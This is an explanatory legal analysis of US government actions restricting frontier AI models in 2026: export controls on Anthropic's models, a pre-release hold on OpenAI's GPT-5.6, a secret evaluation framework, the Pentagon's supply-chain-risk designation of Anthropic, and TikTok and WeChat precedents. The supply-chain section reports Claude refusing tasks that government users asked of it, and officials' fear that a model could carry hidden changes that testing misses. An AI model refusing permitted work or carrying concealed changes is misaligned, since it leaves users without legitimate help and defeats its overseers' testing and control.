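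The Court left open whether judges may still vacate an agency's action under the APA, which cancels the action for everyone. Some judges still do. In December 2025, a Massachusetts judge vacated the administration's halt on approvals for offshore wind leasing, and the government dropped its appeal the following June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit* (2026). Legion had also asked for vacatur, but the power to vacate comes from the APA's review provisions, so section 4821 probably made vacatur unavailable.

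| Who sues | What the court could order | Who could regain access |
|---|---|---|
| Legion alone | The department may not penalize Anthropic for serving Legion | Legion and its Canadian developers |
| A class of customers | The same protection for every member of the class | Everyone in the class |
| Anthropic | The department may not enforce the license requirement against Anthropic | All of Anthropic's customers |
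| Anyone, if the APA applied | Vacatur of the order | All of Anthropic's customers |

An injunction for Legion alone would have been awkward to use. Anthropic would have had to run Fable for a single customer. This was technically possible, since Anthropic reopened Mythos for a list of organizations on June 26, but the company might not have wanted to do it. An appeals court could also have reversed the injunction later. The law is unsettled on whether the government can then punish a company for what it did while the injunction was in effect, and Anthropic would have been taking that risk for one customer.

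A class action avoids some of these problems. One customer can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the *CASA* decision did not rule this out. But the judge first has to certify the class, at least provisionally, which takes time. The customers would also have to be similar enough to share a case, and Fable's users ranged from American companies with no foreign staff to individuals abroad with little constitutional protection.

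### When the order ends before the case

A case becomes moot when a federal court can no longer give the plaintiff anything of practical value, and the court then loses its power over the case. The government can often make a case moot by withdrawing the challenged measure.

*United States Ordnance v. State Department* is a simple example. The State Department had adopted a policy of denying export licenses to U.S. Ordnance, a weapons manufacturer. The company lost in the trial court and appealed. In April 2007, the department sent the company a letter ending the policy and promising to consider its applications case by case. The company agreed that this resolved the immediate issues. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the trial court's judgment. Appeals courts often vacate judgments in moot cases so that a party who never got a full appeal isn't bound by the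 ruling it was challenging.

In 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a company that published files for 3D-printing guns, to take them offline because they might be subject to export controls on weapons. The company sued in 2015 and failed to get a preliminary injunction. In 2018, the department agreed in a settlement to let it publish the files, and the company dismissed its case. Several states then sued in Seattle, where a federal judge blocked the department from carrying out its part of the settlement. When Defense Distributed tried to revive its original lawsuit, the Fifth Circuit refused in 2020 because the agreed dismissal had already ended the case.

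Like the State Department's letter to U.S. Ordnance, Lutnick's June 30 letter ended a restriction on one company. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it, which might have kept a lawsuit from becoming moot.

Courts are suspicious of a defendant who stops doing something during a case but remains free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American citizen sued over his placement on the No Fly List. The government removed him and declared that it would not relist him "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make the case moot. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct, and its declaration did not rule out relisting him for similar actions in the future.

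The government had given Fikre some assurance, but Lutnick gave none and named circumstances in which the controls might return. The department could have replied that a new order would rest on new facts, such as a broken commitment, and would therefore be a different dispute. That reply is reasonable against a claim that the department misjudged the danger in June. It is weaker against Legion's claim that ECRA gave the department no power to issue such an order, because any new order of the same kind would have the same defect.

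Legion could also have used the exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It applies when a measure is too short for a court to rule on it in time and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. An 18-day order easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because Legion would have had to show that it was likely to lose access again, not just that some AI company might receive a letter.

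On these facts, a judge could well have let the case go on, particularly if Anthropic had been the plaintiff. Under *Fikre*, the department would not have had to reveal much. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote separately that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case is moot. Legion also had less to gain once Fable was back. It could have won at most a declaration that the order had been unlawful or an injunction against a future one, and its theory would probably have failed.

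### Paying for the 18 days

A customer that lost money could first try a claim under its contract with Anthropic. American contract law usually excuses a supplier when a government order makes performance impracticable, but only for as long as the order lasts. Many contracts say the same in a force majeure clause, which covers events outside the parties' control. The customer normally doesn't have to pay for what it did not receive. In June, this would have saved subscribers little, because they were getting Fable at no extra charge and could still use the older models.

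A company with only American staff could argue that no order prevented Anthropic from performing the contract, because Lutnick's letter did not forbid it to serve Americans. Anthropic would answer that it could not separate Americans from foreigners in one evening, which is probably a good enough excuse for June 12. The excuse would weaken with each week in which Anthropic could have started checking its business customers' staff. Much would also depend on whether the contract promised Fable specifically or only whatever models Anthropic offered, and on any cap on damages.

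Spencer Fane recommends that customers deal with this before the next order. A contract can set how quickly the supplier must move the customer to another model, and can lower the fees and then let the customer terminate as a suspension goes on. It can also specify whether a stricter safety classifier that blocks more harmless requests counts as a material change to the service. The firm also suggests that customers ask for indemnification if they lose access because the supplier broke its promises to the government. Large customers may get such terms, but a company of Legion's size would probably have to accept the standard ones.

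The government is even less likely to pay. It is immune from suits for damages unless Congress has consented to them, and the APA allows only non-monetary relief. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits some damages claims but excludes claims for interference with contract rights, which is more or less what Legion described.

The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a claim for more than $10,000 goes to the Court of Federal Claims. *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) is an obstacle to such a claim by a customer. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918, and Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it at a low price. The Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. In June 2026 the government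 did not even take the model. A takings claim also presupposes that the official had authority to act, so Legion would have had trouble combining it with the argument that Lutnick had no authority.

Legion probably could not recover its legal fees either. A small company that prevails against the government can sometimes recover them, unless the government's position was substantially justified. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001) that a plaintiff does not prevail merely because the defendant changes course after being sued. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), a civil rights case, the Court applied the same reasoning to drivers who had won a preliminary injunction before the legislature repealed the law they were challenging. Even if a judge had granted Legion an injunction on June 29, Legion would probably have had to pay its own lawyers because of Lutnick's letter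 the next day.

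## The restricted release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

In late June 2026, while Fable and Mythos were still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The company released the model to the public about two weeks later. The administration did not issue an order, and no official published a document that began or ended the restriction.

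### From the request to the general release

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on June 24, and a source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

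The same source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the flagship of three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with the first Mythos model on a test of hacking skill. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

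The limited preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick let listed organizations back onto Mythos 5. Selected organizations could use GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the initial release at the government's request, to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman called the limited release "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch.

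OpenAI's phrase suggests that it only told the government who the partners were, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance. The article also gives OpenAI's account, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI agreed to the arrangement because it considered this the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. But it wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

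The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI announced a public launch that night. On July 9, it opened GPT-5.6 to users of ChatGPT, Codex and the API (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026). The preview had lasted 13 days.

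A White House official disputed that the government had given permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". By that account, OpenAI itself chose to end the restriction. Outsiders can't check what the tests found or whether they changed anyone's mind. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order.

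### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed that order on June 2, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a test and a framework for cooperation with developers.

A classified benchmarking process measures a model's hacking ability and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

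Under the framework, which the order calls voluntary, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports have often described them instead as a period before public release. Under the order, a developer could give only the government access to a model for a month and then serve only selected partners, with no limit on how long that second period lasts. GPT-5.6's preview was limited to selected partners for all 13 days, though the framework did not yet exist.

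Section 3 also contains the disclaimer on which the White House official relied: nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory requirement of licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The disclaimer means only that section 3 creates no licensing power. It does not affect any power that an agency has under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Axios paraphrases the official as saying that the order bars such a requirement, which goes further than the text. Lutnick could therefore send Anthropic his letter ten days later without contradicting the text of the order.

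Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that came to believe the voluntary framework had become compulsory could not sue the government for breaking the disclaimer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring formal licensing. It also warns that major developers might decline to take part in a voluntary system, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

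### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the administration had completed the framework by its deadline but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, so many observers expected the framework to be made public. The official said the administration would not "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

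Officials went over the text with companies at the White House the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those attending. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Uninvited developers did not learn the contents, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) found that even allied governments could not tell whether they might qualify as trusted partners.

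Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who heard the briefings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, August 4, 2026). A company whose model is slightly behind the leaders would have to guess or ask whether the model is covered.

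The framework leaves out models whose developers publish the weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. However, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

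Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the agencies' first response, which ran to 132 pages, revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

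The refusal came in a letter of October 30 from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It withheld all 30 records that the agencies had found, but the government had to supply an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index:

- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.
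- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24. The government offered this as its record of the framework's legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from June 25 to September 17.

To withhold the framework itself, the government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which protects only information that officials have properly classified. That is hard to reconcile with the August remark about unclassified things. Officials may have classified the document later, or the person who spoke to Axios may have spoken imprecisely. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

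The messages to the labs, the earliest of which is from the day before OpenAI's preview began, help settle what happened with GPT-5.6. The government says it derived the partner names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director. This matches OpenAI's account of sending names and receiving feedback, and suggests that the feedback amounted to approving particular customers. The White House official's denial of any permission concerned the public launch, so it does not directly conflict with the messages. But the government was evidently deciding who could use some models before the launch, and was still doing so in September.

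### Challenging a request

OpenAI's legal position differed from Anthropic's in almost every important respect. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had no letter that it could show to a judge.

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary, by letter | Two White House offices |
| Legal basis given | ECRA and the EAR | None made public |
| Stated penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
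| Formal way to seek relief | A license application and probably an internal appeal | None |
| What ended it | Lutnick's letter of June 30 | OpenAI's public launch |

A lawsuit over the request would have had one advantage over Legion's, because nobody has said that the request to OpenAI rested on ECRA, whose exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act was an obstacle for Legion. But the Act generally lets courts review only *final* agency action. Under the Supreme Court's test in Bennett v. Spear (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine someone's rights or duties or have legal consequences. The government would argue that officials were still testing GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI was free to refuse.

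Courts sometimes find that a polite government request is coercive. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, although the commission could not punish anyone itself. The Court applied the same principle in NRA v. Vullo (2024) to a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA. Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic could serve as the threat behind the request to OpenAI. But both precedents concern officials who wanted to suppress speech, and a judge might well see worry about a model's hacking ability as a different motive.

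OpenAI would have been the best plaintiff, but it expected to satisfy the government within weeks and so had little reason to sue. A customer who sued would have had one advantage over the social media users in Murthy v. Missouri (2024), who failed partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. OpenAI had publicly given the government's request as its reason for limiting access. But a judge could only have told officials to stop asking, and could not have ordered OpenAI to launch.

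The lack of published criteria makes being left off the list worse. A hospital software company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June could not have known whether OpenAI had never proposed it or officials had removed it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues more generally that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

A request also has advantages over an order like the one in June. Nobody lost a model they already relied on, and OpenAI's foreign engineers could keep working on GPT-5.6 without an export license. OpenAI could also negotiate over the list of partners without risking prosecution for a mistake. But these advantages depend on officials remaining reasonable, because no rule sets a point at which they must stop asking.

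### Licensing or cooperation

When the president signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that its voluntary program was really an involuntary system of preapproval. After the request to OpenAI, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. He thought even the administration did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release.

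Adam Conner argues more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the executive branch now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, and the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries that the government can exercise its discretion in secret. As a hypothetical example, he says the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart without anyone finding out. He has no evidence that this has happened.

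The administration describes the same events as voluntary cooperation on security. It says that models with Mythos-like abilities could help criminals and hostile states, that officials want to see adequate safeguards first, and that the companies make the final decision. The source who explained the OpenAI request to Axios denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed. Staged releases also predate the government's requests. The Information reports that Anthropic released the first Mythos in a similar way in April.

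In the strict legal sense, the administration is right. A license is a permission without which an act is unlawful, and OpenAI would have broken no known law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But OpenAI had planned to do so and changed its plans because the government asked. Two weeks earlier, a competitor had declined a similar request and lost access to its foreign market by evening. This very likely influenced OpenAI's decision, even though the company had been cooperating with officials before that happened.

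So Conner and Ball seem right that the practical effect is licensing, at least for the few American companies with closed models at the frontier. The word may even imply more protection than developers have. An applicant for an export license has a deadline for the government's decision and is owed written reasons for a refusal. If the August framework gives AI developers similar protections, they have not been made public. Conner would rather have Congress set the rules, and several bills would replace the framework with a statutory power.

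## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, three months before the export order, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded its Claude models from military work. That month, Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day. A trial judge in California has since ruled for the company, and an appeals court in Washington has ruled for the government.

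The designation barred certain customers from using Claude. It did not withdraw any model from the public, and Anthropic kept selling to everyone else.

### The contract dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

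In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

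Pentagon officials objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A military would understandably refuse to work that way.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

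At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction for "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

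That last sentence could have affected the public if officials had enforced it literally, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and also host Claude. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for it.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. The next day, as Anthropic received notice of them, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

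### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. According to Lawfare, Congress enacted § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can exclude | A supplier of technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command | A supplier of information technology, from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
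| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Required findings | The exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To congressional committees, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first; an agency head who finds an urgent security need can delay this |
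| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

The two sections also define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 also covers a person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. It would be odd to call a supplier an adversary for openly limiting what its product does, but less odd, though still debatable, to say it manipulates how the product works.

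Neither statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from all dealings with Anthropic or let the President exclude a supplier from the whole government by social media post. Another Lawfare analysis found no apparent statutory basis for Trump's instruction.

### The first rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because the 2018 act lets only the D.C. Circuit review an exclusion under § 4713. On March 9 it petitioned that court and also sued in San Francisco over the President's instruction, Hegseth's post and the use of § 3252.

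Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She found it likely that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and skipped steps that Congress required. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Her order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to do that and to change suppliers by any lawful means.

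The Pentagon's chief technology officer responded that the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). He was right about the Pentagon's own contracts, because Lin had no power over the § 4713 exclusion.

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have paused that exclusion until the court ruled, but three judges refused on April 8. They accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and sped up the case for that reason, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But they saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation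 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

MeriTalk reports that under the two rulings combined, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts, and defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors could still use it for anything else, and other agencies could keep using it.

### The ruling for Anthropic

The government appealed Lin's injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided its case. Lin went on to issue a final ruling on August 27, granting Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, made when the important facts are not in dispute.

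The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it goes into use. Government lawyers then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes that testing would miss.

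This second argument is better than the first, because nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left "trust", Lin wrote, and officials said they had lost it partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin therefore found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. To rebut this, the government had to show it would have taken the same measures anyway. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequences, and that officials acted only when he rejected a contract term. She was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern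 until the dispute became public.

Lin held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. Officials had shown no emergency, and a conversation could have cleared up their mistake about access to deployed models. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that required the Pentagon to give Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, advance notice before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

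Her remaining findings concerned § 3252 and the APA:

- Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, because Congress was concerned with covert attacks and the company had stated its position openly.
- Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that anyone had considered them, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any.
- The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead.
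- The stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security three days before he announced that it was a danger, and the government later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work.

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon without vacating it, so that it would stay in force while officials corrected the errors. Courts sometimes do this when an agency has made only procedural mistakes, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Hesai case. Lin refused because Hegseth had also misapplied the statute. Vacatur under the APA would not stop agencies from carrying out the President's instruction, so she held that Anthropic was also entitled to a permanent injunction.

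Anthropic did lose one claim outright, that the President had acted ultra vires (beyond his legal authority), but it had argued the point only in passing. Legion would have had to rely on the same kind of claim against the June order.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it.

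Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. It trains the model to refuse certain tasks and to follow principles that the company wrote. More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. In the majority's view, these facts gave the Pentagon "ample support" for concluding that Claude might not perform as needed.

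This reasoning is the government's strongest argument because it does not depend on Anthropic secretly planning anything. To a commander, a model's refusal of an order in combat is equally bad for the mission whether it comes from sincere safety training or from malice.

The evidence for the designation looks weaker in Lin's account. The refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a comment to a software vendor. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents do not show Claude failing on a military task, but a judge who defers to the Pentagon's predictions could still find them sufficient.

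The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly giving Anthropic notice and reasons, and then a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On free speech, it held that officials had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

Judge Henderson dissented. At oral argument in May she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Her dissent evidently turned on the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she thought Anthropic did not meet. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has her arguing that it did, but that would have been a reason to join the majority.)

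Critics have focused on the same definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. These critics have a point because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read such a phrase in light of the words before it. Without that limit, an agency could exclude almost any software company that restricts how customers use its product.

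On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

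### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the answer is in the statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit could ask whether "any person" might manipulate the product. Section 4713 also expressly lets an agency act before giving notice if the need is urgent.

The statutes can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because the same First Amendment applies in both. The judges also read much the same justification, because the reasons for the § 4713 exclusion came largely from Michael's memo, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes.

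The timing does not show whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing the contract term or for publicly criticizing it, because Amodei did both in his statement of February 26, the day before the punishment. The government can cite the February 24 meeting, when Hegseth made the designation depend on the contract, while Anthropic can cite the February 27 posts, which are mostly about the company's attitude and politics.

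The breadth of the measures is more informative. A disagreement over contract terms can explain why the Pentagon would exclude Claude from its own systems, the only measure before the D.C. Circuit, but not why a housing finance agency had to stop using Claude or why a military supplier could not use it for unrelated business. Lin was also reviewing those measures, which retaliation explains much better. Lin's finding is therefore most convincing for the broadest measures, and the D.C. Circuit's for the narrowest. The § 3252 designation falls between these in breadth, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile on it.

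| Measure | Whom it barred from using Claude | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The President's instruction | All federal agencies | Lin held that agencies could not lawfully carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company doing business with the military, for any purpose | Lin held it unlawful, and the government did not defend it |
| Designation under § 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors, in national security systems | Lin held it unlawful and ordered vacatur |
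| Exclusion under § 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

Hegseth made the exclusion much harder to lift by using two statutes, because Anthropic had to defeat the designations under both to be eligible for Pentagon work again. The designation under § 4713 survived. That statute has the broader definition of supply-chain risk, and challenges under it skip the trial court, so a government that expects a lawsuit has good reason to choose it first.

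### Effects beyond the Pentagon

A restriction that applies only to some customers can drive away others. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures before Lin blocked them in March. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

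The September ruling revived some of that pressure. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by Blank Rome lawyers, suggests that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The § 4713 exclusion does not require them to stop, but a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that none of its Pentagon work involved it.

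## The TikTok and WeChat bans

The best-documented federal attempts to shut off a widely used software service targeted two Chinese apps, the video platform TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. President Trump tried to ban both by executive order in 2020, but judges blocked the orders and President Biden later withdrew them. Congress passed a law against TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld it, but Trump, back in office, declined to enforce it. WeChat never went offline in the United States, and TikTok was offline for less than a day.

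### The 2020 orders

On August 6, 2020, Trump signed an order against each app under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute. He was worried that the apps collected vast amounts of data about Americans and that the Chinese government could get it through the apps' owners, ByteDance and Tencent. The orders gave the Commerce Secretary 45 days to list the prohibited transactions.

The Secretary published both lists on September 18. They prohibited app stores from offering downloads or updates, and hosting and network companies from carrying the apps' traffic. The WeChat list also covered payments. Neither list made it illegal to use the apps, but an app that can't update or reach a nearby server soon becomes useless. The Secretary said publicly that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes".

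The TikTok prohibitions came in two stages. App stores had to comply by September 27 and everyone else by November 12. Nichols (2020), in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, explains that the department wanted to reduce some of the risk immediately while leaving time to negotiate a sale.

### WeChat's users go to court

WeChat's users, not its owner, brought the case that kept it running. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), a nonprofit and several individual and business users asked the federal district court in San Francisco for a preliminary injunction. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity with more than 400 clients, most of whom were elderly, had limited English, or both. She had spent about a month trying to move them to other apps, with little success.

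Judge Laurel Beeler granted the injunction on September 19, the day before the ban would have taken effect. She found "serious questions" about whether the ban violated the First Amendment. Many Chinese speakers had no real substitute for WeChat, partly because China blocks Facebook and WhatsApp. She accepted that the government had shown a significant security interest, but found that it had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would serve that interest. The government had obvious milder options, such as keeping the app off its own devices.

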